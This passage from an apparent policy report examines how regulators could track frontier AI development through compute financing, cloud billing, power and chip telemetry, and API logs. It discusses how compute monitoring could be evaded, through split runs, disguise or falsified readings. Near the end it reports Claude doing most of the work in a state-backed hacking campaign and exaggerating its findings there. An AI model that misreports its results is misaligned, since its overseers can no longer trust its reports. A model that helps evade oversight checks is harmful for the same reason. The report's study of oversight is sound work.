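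Growth in power understates growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. Over 20 months at those rates, power grows fourfold and compute about sevenfold.

Much of the extra compute can arrive with little or no construction. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projected that power at Google's Omaha site would rise by about two-thirds by late 2028, from 237 to 395 MW, while compute would rise four and a half times. A regulator who watched only permits and construction would see only the smaller increase, in power. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but labels this "speculative".

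Some capacity also comes online suddenly. Epoch AI's record of Colossus 2 shows no working compute on 8 September 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents on 19 October. Construction had been visible for months, but evidence of working chips gave almost no notice.

### Anthropic's $50 billion buildout

In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly all of that sum to two sets of loans, one for chips and one for buildings.

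Anthropic wanted more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, without having to buy them. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo therefore committed $34.5 billion to a special purpose company, which exists only for this transaction. It borrows the money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans, and the racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying.

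Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs together with Google, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is not guaranteed, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom puts up no cash at the start, and it profits from the sale of the chips.

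The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data-centre capacity at five sites. They will rent the finished space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will rent it to Anthropic. Google backs Fluidstack's rent payments. If Fluidstack misses rent at one of the sites, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt.

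The size of a loan is only a rough guide to the size of the site. At Abernathy, the smallest site, the project company borrowed $1.3 billion for 168 MW, or about $7.7 million per megawatt. River Bend's loan was $3.25 billion for 245 MW, or $13.3 million per megawatt. An official who applied Abernathy's ratio to River Bend's loan would have overestimated the site's capacity at about 420 MW.

Adding the two sets of loans together and expecting 2.4 GW would also count the same capacity twice, since the buildings will house the chips. Epoch AI's standard estimate for servers and networks is $26 billion per gigawatt, so $34.5 billion should buy about 1.3 GW of hardware, close to the 1.43 GW that the buildings can hold. A supervisor could do this calculation quickly, and it would expose most double counting.

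### Who could have known, and when

Anthropic first announced the extra TPUs in October 2025 and said that well over 1 GW would come online in 2026, according to TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion*. The chip loans became public eight months later, on 10 June 2026, when Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) described a schedule for drawing the money over several years. On 1 June, Anthropic had given a confidential draft of its share prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus became public on 26 October.

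| Date | Record | What a regulator could have learned | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Announcement of more TPUs | Type of chip, rough scale, target year | Anyone |
| November 2025 | $50 billion plan | Budget and country | Anyone |
| Mostly early 2026 | Loans and leases for the sites | Place, megawatts, tenant, guarantor | Lenders; others in part |
| 1 June 2026 | Draft prospectus | Compute spending and future commitments | The SEC |
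| 10 June 2026 | Announcement of the chip loans | Money committed for more than 1 GW | Anyone |
| Mid-2026 to 2027 | Requests to draw on the chip loans | How much equipment had arrived | Lenders and borrower |
| 26 October 2026 | Public prospectus | Spending, suppliers, partial split of compute | Anyone |

The racks had begun to arrive by August 2026, about ten months after the first announcement. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027, which suggests that much of the equipment will arrive after 2026. TradeInformer's account implies that these are the same chips Anthropic announced in October 2025. If so, the original date was too early for many of them.

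The draw requests would probably be the most useful record in the table. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so that the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment securing it. An official with access to those requests would get an update on deliveries every three or four weeks. The public announcements are vague by comparison, and the prospectus was published months after the first racks arrived.

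The timing also shows a gap inside government. The SEC had Anthropic's draft prospectus almost five months before the public did, but its job is to protect investors, and other bodies test models. Some of the figures reached journalists first. IBTimes UK says Reuters reported on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus on 29 September.

### Debt in other companies' accounts

A regulator who read only Anthropic's accounts would miss much of this borrowing. The special purpose company owes the $34.5 billion and the project companies owe the $15.2 billion, while Anthropic owes rent. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) warns that such deals create "shadow balance sheets", large obligations that don't appear as ordinary debt in the AI company's accounts. The warning is about financial risk, but the same deals also spread the evidence about compute across several companies.

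Before the prospectus came out, outsiders had to collect the details from Anthropic's business partners. Cape Fear Advisors did so in July 2026 in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Details of the chip company's debt were spread across four other companies' filings. SpaceX's own prospectus listed a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters. A deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

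Chains of tenants also make it hard to tell who will use a site's capacity. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf rents to Fluidstack, with a guarantee from Google, and Anthropic is only Fluidstack's customer. Someone who read TeraWulf's contracts alone might well have concluded that the capacity was for Google. Even a regulator who knew about Anthropic couldn't attribute the whole site to it, because Epoch AI also lists G42, an Emirati company, as a user.

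### A new model or more customers

Knowing that Anthropic will have another gigawatt doesn't reveal how the company will use it. Anthropic's prospectus gives the best available figures on how a leading developer divides its compute, but not the full split. Tom's Hardware worked out the rest for the first half of 2026. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

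The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving customers fell over the year, even though its revenue grew fourteenfold. Part of the reason may be a shortage of compute, since Anthropic says that customers want more than it can supply.

An earlier estimate, for 2025, shows how rough such divisions can be without a prospectus. Epoch AI took its figure for research and training, $4.1 billion, directly from a press report. For inference, it used a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. This put the cost of serving customers at $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI treated as compute.

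Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small part of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to other research and development, including experiments. Final runs account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP than of the money, because they keep chips busier than experiments, which lose time to debugging, failed jobs and waiting.

Suppose a developer gives two-thirds of its compute to research and a fifth of that to the final training run of its next model. The run gets about 13% of the total. An official who assumed that it would get everything, as in the New Carlisle calculation, would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 7.5, compared with the satellite method's error of a factor of 1.4. The experiments still matter for capability because developers use them to find more efficient methods.

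Developers can move machines between serving customers and developing models with no outward sign. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and has built software that assigns jobs to different chips in different companies' clouds (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The same gigawatt could serve customers for most of the year and then train a model. But when a partner such as Amazon or Microsoft sells access to a developer's model from its own cloud, the developer may be unable to switch those machines to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

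Capacity can also pass from one developer to another without any change visible from the air. Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre when it opened in 2024, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor, as its user.

Anthropic's figure for research also includes its staff's use of Claude, so a rise could mean a bigger training run, more experiments or more work done by AI inside the company. A regulator would want to tell these apart, but Anthropic hasn't said how it divides the total.

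### Raised, borrowed, promised and spent

Only some of the large sums reported in AI news give a company money it could spend on chips. In an equity round, investors buy new shares, and the company can spend the cash on anything, including salaries. Epoch AI charts only closed rounds, because the press often reports rounds that are still being negotiated. It also separates out secondary sales, which produce similar headlines but give the company no money, because the sellers are employees or earlier investors.

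Debt raised for a particular cluster is a more direct sign of coming hardware than long-term purchase commitments are, although the headline figure is a maximum until the borrower draws the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November to show $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

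Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the $900.9 billion would last more than 22 years. The $70.7 billion is more useful for a forecast. It commits Anthropic to spending about 1.8 times its current yearly rate within a year. Anthropic may well spend even more, because its compute costs have been growing about fourfold a year and it buys short-term capacity when it runs out.

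Spending is the most dependable of these figures. Anthropic records the expense as the compute becomes available, so its accounts track delivered capacity fairly closely. But spending figures also arrive last. Epoch AI, for example, published its third-quarter figure on 18 November, seven weeks after the quarter ended.

### When announcements mislead

Contract totals can exceed what anyone has firmly agreed to buy. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month, but after early 2027 either side can leave on 90 days' notice. From then on, only about three months' rent, roughly $9 billion, is firmly committed. Other contracts in the prospectus are much stricter. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. Adding the SpaceX and Google totals would combine a maximum with a minimum, so the sum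 would not show how much Anthropic has committed to spend.

On 29 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic's commitments totalled at least $518 billion, of which about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion on 26 October, and the amended prospectus gave a figure of $900.9 billion two weeks later. Anthropic did sign new contracts during 2026, but the three figures also count different things, so a regulator who followed the headlines could have mistaken the whole increase, almost three-quarters in six weeks, for growth in Anthropic's plans.

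Double counting is another problem. One gigawatt of TPUs could have appeared in the news as a chip announcement, part of an investment plan, a loan and a lease. S&P Global also describes technology companies that invest in AI start-ups, which then spend the money on the investors' cloud services. The same dollars are counted as an equity round and again as cloud revenue, though they buy compute only once.

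Plans also change after the announcement. By May 2026, Stargate, OpenAI's venture with Oracle and SoftBank, had about 7 GW of planned capacity towards a 10 GW target. Six months later, Abilene, at 824 MW, was the only Stargate site among the three largest working AI data centres. Epoch AI leaves out planned sites until construction starts, a sensible rule for a regulator to copy. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, found in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that build times had shortened by five months for projects that break ground.

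Even visible construction can stop. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, and anyone still using the old schedule would have expected the capacity too early. Ceasing to count the site would also have been a mistake, because by November 2026 it was the largest planned data centre that Epoch AI tracked.

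## What can a cloud provider learn about a customer's workload?

A compute provider bills for every chip-hour and monitors its machines for faults. The resulting records show how big a customer's job, or workload, is and often what kind of job it is. Someone observing the data centre from outside knows far less, and can't tell whether it is training a model or answering customers' requests.

### What a provider records

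Heim and colleagues sort providers' records by how close they come to the content of the customer's work.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is responsible for the job |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
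| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines work together, and on what kind of job |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The compute the customer really used |
| Content | Code, data, training settings | No | The model's design, its training data, the tests it took |

Providers promise in their terms that staff won't look at a customer's code or data without permission, unless the cluster needs repair or the law requires it. A provider therefore doesn't know what data a developer used to train a model, how the developer designed it or whether anyone tested it for dangerous capabilities.

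Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in AI regulation. As a securer, a provider would protect its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it would store selected information about who used how much compute. As a verifier, it would check who its customers are and compare what they say about their workloads with its own records. As an enforcer, it could refuse compute to customers who break the rules.

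Cloud providers already keep most of the necessary records and can close an account at any time. But they can't block a particular model, because they don't know which model a customer is running. Their security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. Reporting to government would be a separate duty. A provider might keep records and share them only when an official asks, except when a customer starts a very large training run, which it would report on its own initiative.

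In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and put billing and usage records in the most mature class, "currently deployable". Their weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own machines.

### Counting the FLOP

Heim and colleagues' term for estimating how much compute a customer has used is "compute accounting". The simplest version needs only billing records, the chip's specifications and one assumption:

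compute used = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed that the job achieves, doesn't appear on the bill. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that developers have commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 3 days and reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, in about 29. A provider that alerted a regulator at 10²⁵ would therefore give nearly four weeks' notice before the run reached 10²⁶.

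The result depends heavily on details that the provider may not know. An H100 is about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and the earlier estimate for New Carlisle used the 8-bit speed. The customer's code determines the format, and the provider can't read that code. The table shows how many days 100,000 H100s would need.

| Utilisation | 10²⁵ FLOP, 16-bit | 10²⁶ FLOP, 16-bit | 10²⁵ FLOP, 8-bit | 10²⁶ FLOP, 8-bit |
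|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 | 38.6 | 1.9 | 19.3 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 28.9 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 23.1 | 1.2 | 11.6 |

The same cluster might reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 or 39 days. An official who has only the bills should probably assume the fastest case and then ask the customer.

Measurements from the machines can narrow the range. Some providers log how busy each chip is. The chips also have counters for the instructions they carry out, though reading these may require the chip maker's software. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

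Even a rough total of a customer's compute use limits how large any single job could have been. If the whole account used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no job in it can have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider doesn't need to find out what the jobs were. The provider can rule out nearly all customers this way. A total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is ambiguous, because it could be one enormous training run, thirty smaller ones or several months of answering requests.

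Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of a job as well as its total compute. A customer could start a run with one provider and finish it with another so that neither total reached the threshold, but each part would still run at the speed of a frontier-sized job.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

To find out what the compute was for, a provider has to classify the workload, which is possible because training repeats a rigid cycle. Thousands of chips each run a share of the data through the model and calculate corrections to the weights. They then exchange these corrections so that they all start the next cycle with the same weights. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a cycle lasts about a second, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Because the chips work in step, their dips coincide,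 and the whole building's power draw should rise and fall about once a second.

Power use during inference fluctuates without a regular pattern, because requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software adds and removes requests at every step.

Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because inference needs only two of the six operations per parameter in the formula for training compute, the two that make the prediction. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that training uses about three times the energy.

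Network traffic can also help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running a service for the public. Heim and colleagues expect a large pre-training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy, patterned traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet. A service open to the public constantly exchanges data with its customers.

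### What the experiments found

By 2024, researchers had built classifiers (programs that sort jobs into categories) with 95% accuracy on AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues, writing that year, doubted that a commercial cloud would see the same accuracy, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every mistake sent a false report to a regulator. Three experiments from 2026 provide better evidence, although none measured a frontier training run.

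In a paper published in June, Rahman and Tajdari detected training jobs using sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. Once a second, they read nine counters, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job, and the counters contain no code, weights or training data. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a classifier from some of the jobs and tested it on 30-second stretches of the others. It classified 98.2% of the stretches correctly, identifying 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of everything else. When they left one chip model out of the data used to build the classifier, it still classified more than 99% of that chip's data correctly, so a regulator might not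 need new examples each time Nvidia releases a chip.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the headline figure suggests, because training made up over 60% of the test jobs. If only one job in a hundred in a real cloud were training, then out of 10,000 jobs the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 300, so only a quarter of its alarms would be right. A provider can avoid most false alarms by checking only customers with very large clusters. It can also raise the probability the classifier must assign to a job before flagging it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider that doesn't want to annoy its customers. It is also uncertain whether the results hold at larger scale, since the largest machines they tested had eight chips and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

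Trusting readings from inside a chip requires trusting the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore measured from outside, clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and taking 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available AI models and 25 kinds of other work. The classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though the AI models in the test were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which probably draws less power because the chip is waiting for data from memory.

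That result comes from one chip under favourable conditions. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every recording of training contained at least one complete update, whereas five seconds picked at random from a real run might contain none. An auditor would also need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

One meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install. In October, Kimpson and colleagues reported on whether training's regular power fluctuations would still be detectable there, amid the building's other power use. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. A main job used 90% of the power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in half the simulations and inference in the other half.

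Their detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in every piece. It then searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next, because the frequency of a real run drifts, for example when chips overheat or one slow component holds up the others. A simpler test that looks for a single fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% when the frequency drifted slightly. The drift-following detector found at least 96% of runs at every level of drift, with the alarm level set so that 1% of five-minute windows without a main training run would cause a false alarm. It needs only two readings a second, provided that the meter doesn't average them over more than half a second.

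As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so even a simulated rate is progress. It is uncertain how far the simulated rate applies to real buildings. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. The detector also responds to any power use that rises and falls at about the right regular interval, including fluctuations caused by some large batches of inference and by the chips' own power controllers.

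Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy of all three methods, and it can cost the operator extra compute.

### Three false alarms a day

A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day in a building with no large training run, because a day contains 288 such windows. If the windows are independent, the building would have at least one false alarm on 94% of days, which is too often for an official to send an inspector every time.

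The solution is to judge all of a day's windows together, because false alarms are scattered, while a real training run triggers an alarm in nearly every window. A building would have ten or more false alarms by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand. An undisguised training run would trigger at least 276 alarms in a day.

Kimpson and colleagues tested a counting rule of this kind and also a more refined method, which doesn't have to wait for the day to end. It turns each window into a number:

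evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training as this one. A suspicious window with a p of 1% gives 5, and an ordinary one with a p of 50% gives about 0.7. The method multiplies these numbers together as the day goes on and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. If only one window is suspicious, the ordinary windows around it pull the product back down. Five suspicious windows in a row, which take 25 minutes, are enough to raise the alarm because 5⁵ is 3,125.

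In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms, or about one every 670 days, compared with three every day. This estimate is valid only if false alarms are independent of each other. If a machine in a real building spent weeks producing a signal with the same rhythm as training, its false alarms would cluster and the overall rate would rise. The verifier would first have to record how that building behaves when nobody is training in it.

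### Runs split between providers

A customer could try to stay under a legal compute threshold by dividing a training run between several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that authorities could usually detect this. Each provider would compare every job with limits on total compute, compute per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It would label a job as training if it exceeds all three limits, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. The limit on total compute would be about a hundredth of the legal threshold, because the pieces of a divided run are small. Someone would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed was too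 high, an official would investigate.

A single provider cannot calculate the total compute of a training run that a customer splits across several providers. If a customer does 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a run with each of five providers, each has a record of a job at a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and only someone with all five records can tell that the run has reached it. Providers would therefore have to share their records of large jobs with each other or with a central body.

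Seferis and Fist suggest that providers share customer identifiers instead of names. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, or nobody could add up its records across providers. Every provider would therefore have to know who its customers are, which is the purpose of the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that the proposal borrows from banking. Providers would also have to share records across borders, and Seferis and Fist think the main difficulty is getting governments to agree to this.

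Their case rests on stated assumptions, not an experiment. They accept extra false alarms because they assume that few companies can afford a frontier run, which would leave few customers to inspect. That assumption already looks optimistic. They want the limit on speed low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years, but about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three years. By Epoch AI's count, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would fill more than 7,000 clusters of that size, so inspectors would need another way to narrow the list of customers.

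Seferis and Fist also say their method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models in separate parts with almost no data passing between the sites, because there would be no traffic to connect the parts. So far, researchers have managed something like this only with small models.

### Knowing that a run is under way

Even if all of this works and a regulator learns that a developer has started a training run on 100,000 chips, the regulator still won't know what the model will be able to do. A provider can count FLOP much more accurately than an analyst with satellite images, but even a perfect count leaves the 6.4-fold margin from Mertens and colleagues' data.

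A regulator would learn little from finding out that a leading company is training a model, because these companies are nearly always training something. It would learn more from knowing when an unusually large run begins, how fast it uses compute and when it stops. The end date is probably the most useful, because a new model may then exist. The developer is likely to spend the following weeks on post-training and tests, so an official would know when to ask for results. But a run can also stop because it has failed, and the provider's records might look much the same in either case.

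Post-training is harder to recognise. Heim and colleagues call classification "likely feasible" for large-scale pre-training and inference, but make no such claim for later stages. None of the three experiments lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for grading, which is inference, and updates its weights in between. A classifier could well mistake this for a service with many customers. The bill would still show the chip-hours, but the provider might attribute them to growing demand. That would be a serious error for early warning, because most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 probably came from this kind of training.

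A provider could also ask customers what they are running. Heim and colleagues suggest that it collect a declaration from every customer with enough hardware for a frontier model, compare the declaration with the automatic classification, and follow up when the two disagree or the classification is uncertain. For reinforcement learning, the declaration may be better evidence than the classification, at least until someone tests the classifiers on reinforcement learning workloads.

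### Who checks the provider?

A regulator who relies on cloud records also needs some assurance that the provider has reported them honestly. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor checks how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. Their concern is export control. The US might one day let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it limits the compute it sells to non-US customers, and someone would then have to verify the company's figures. (The paper was written before the November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips.) An audited, dated total for each large customer would be equally useful for compute accounting.

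Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as new to export control, moderately effective and relatively invasive. They rate checking whether a customer's stated purpose fits its line of business as not invasive but of low effectiveness. They think authorities could introduce either measure within about a year. Because the US export agency is short of staff and money, Avellar and Grunewald would like accredited private auditors to do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

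Heim and colleagues would apply a provider's duties to a developer with its own data centre, even if the developer described the use as internal, but its records would still be self-reported. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

The right sensor depends on whom the regulator trusts. A cloud customer controls its own software but not the machine it runs on, so a provider can rely on the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used. A developer that owns the machine could supply false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would require tamper-proof counters on the chips, a secure signature on the data and protection for the monitoring software. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls of this sort, and that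 it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe and Kimpson and colleagues' meter avoid that wait, because the auditor would own the sensor. The meter is more practical for a large site, which has thousands of chips but few supply lines. However, it is less informative, since it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one in the same building, and determining a run's size would require other data. It might sensibly be used to check the developer's own logs. If the logs show a cluster serving customers throughout March, but the meter recorded the periodic pattern of training all month, the regulator has a reason to visit.

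### Keeping customers' secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep cloud records private. A competitor who knew the size and dates of a training run could guess when the next model would appear. Sometimes the provider is itself a competitor, as when Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. If the records were shared more widely, more people could leak them.

Heim and colleagues mainly propose collecting and sharing as little data as possible. Only customers with enough compute for a frontier model would be scrutinized. Officials could see high-level usage figures on request, but the provider would keep the detailed records unless an enforcement case required them. For general statistics, the government would receive anonymous totals. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies. This makes the scheme easier to run legally,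 but it won't reassure a company worried about its competitors.

The risk also depends on how detailed the measurements are. Rahman and Tajdari's counters, read once a second, record only physical effects such as heat and power use. Much faster measurements can reveal far more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models, and even to reconstruct users' text. A regulator's probe could therefore become a target for spies. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed only slightly worse when it used one reading in 256. An auditor could therefore record much less data, although even that might reveal secrets.

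Confidential computing is a more ambitious response. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which keeps code and data hidden from the owner of the machine. The chip can also produce a signed statement about what ran there, so a customer could prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that it had left a certain dataset out of training, or that a model had achieved a particular score on a particular test. A signed test score would be evidence about capability, which bills and power readings can't provide. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered the technique unproven in commercial use. It would give a regulator early warning only if the developer had to run the right tests during training.

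## What does API traffic show, and how late?

A cloud provider normally can't read its customers' data, but a developer that sells access to its own model receives every request in readable form. The developer can see what people ask the model to do and, often, whether it succeeded. API traffic is therefore more direct evidence of capability than any bill or power reading, but it arrives late.

### The contents of a log

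Each API request includes the name of the model and a key, which is a secret code that identifies the paying account. The developer's log adds the time, the sender's internet address and the number of tokens in and out. Tokens in are the text, files and data the customer sends, and tokens out are what the model writes, usually including its reasoning. Some customers give the model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and the log then lists each time the model asks to use one (a tool call). Developers may also keep the text of requests and answers for a while, though some business customers' contracts forbid it.

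When a company uses Anthropic's Claude models through a reseller such as Amazon's or Google's cloud, the reseller has the account, payment details and token counts, and Anthropic may learn little more than the totals. A routing service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many developers, can see customers switch from one developer's model to another's. No single developer can see this, and the router may look like one very large customer to each of them. Published usage studies have the same gaps. A study by Anthropic (2026), for example, covers only its chat service, Claude.ai, and its own API, so it leaves out all use of Claude through resellers.

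The account holder isn't always the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole a victim's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the log showed their activity under the victim's account.

### Traffic starts after the capability exists

API traffic doesn't show a model until customers have access to it. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Even Anthropic's complete customer logs for those months would have contained no requests to these models.

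Such internal use before release is common, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Leaving out internal models can also change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself), a commentary on METR's report, Zvi argues that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

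Customer traffic can still begin before a capability is widely used, particularly when a developer starts with a restricted preview and the first logs come from a few dozen partners.

### Uses that nobody tested for

API traffic can reveal dangerous skills that a developer had not thought to test for, and new tests can then measure how those skills change. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people were using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, a category of misuse it had not described in its earlier threat reports. Alongside the report, its staff built new tests of weapons development and of locating people from scraps of information. The tests showed steady progress from model to model.

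Anthropic found these cases by investigating suspicious accounts, linking them through account details and reading what the users had written. Individual requests could look harmless because the users had split their work across many sessions. A group in northern Yemen hid what its guidance software was for, then test-fired a rocket and came back within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed. In another case, Anthropic counted how often a user had mentioned particular weapons systems, but cautioned that the counts show the user's interests rather than achievements.

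Traffic can also show that a model is working for longer without help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking group it calls GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic concluded, mainly from the pattern of the traffic, that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work independently. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, which is too fast for a person to direct one by one. Claude also took in far more data than it produced in text, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the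 next step.

Speed alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because any script can send requests quickly. The content of the traffic is better evidence, because it shows whether Claude was choosing the next step. The 80–90% figure is Claude's share of the work and doesn't measure quality. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had found a similar operation in which people still directed the attack throughout. The difference may reflect a more capable model, or it may reflect the software GTG-1002 had built to break an attack into innocent-looking tasks and pass them to several copies of Claude. The hacking tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs. Separating the effect of a better model from that of better software around it would require running an older and a newer model inside the same software,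 which can't be done from logs.

The later spread of the method is easier to establish. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it used by every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. A regulator could use this kind of evidence to judge how quickly a skill spreads from a well-funded group to everyone else, but not to calculate a rate, because Anthropic picked the most notable cases. Anthropic has also analysed a larger set, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though this includes only users who got caught. It found that how users organised the AI's work distinguished the dangerous ones from the rest, and that technical skill no longer did.

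### Usage studies

Usage studies describe ordinary customers rather than the rare events covered in threat reports. For its January 2026 study, Anthropic took anonymised transcripts from November 2025 and had Claude answer the same questions about each, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude had succeeded. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer, much as it does in METR's tests. In principle, a developer could therefore estimate something like a time horizon from real work, without building test tasks.

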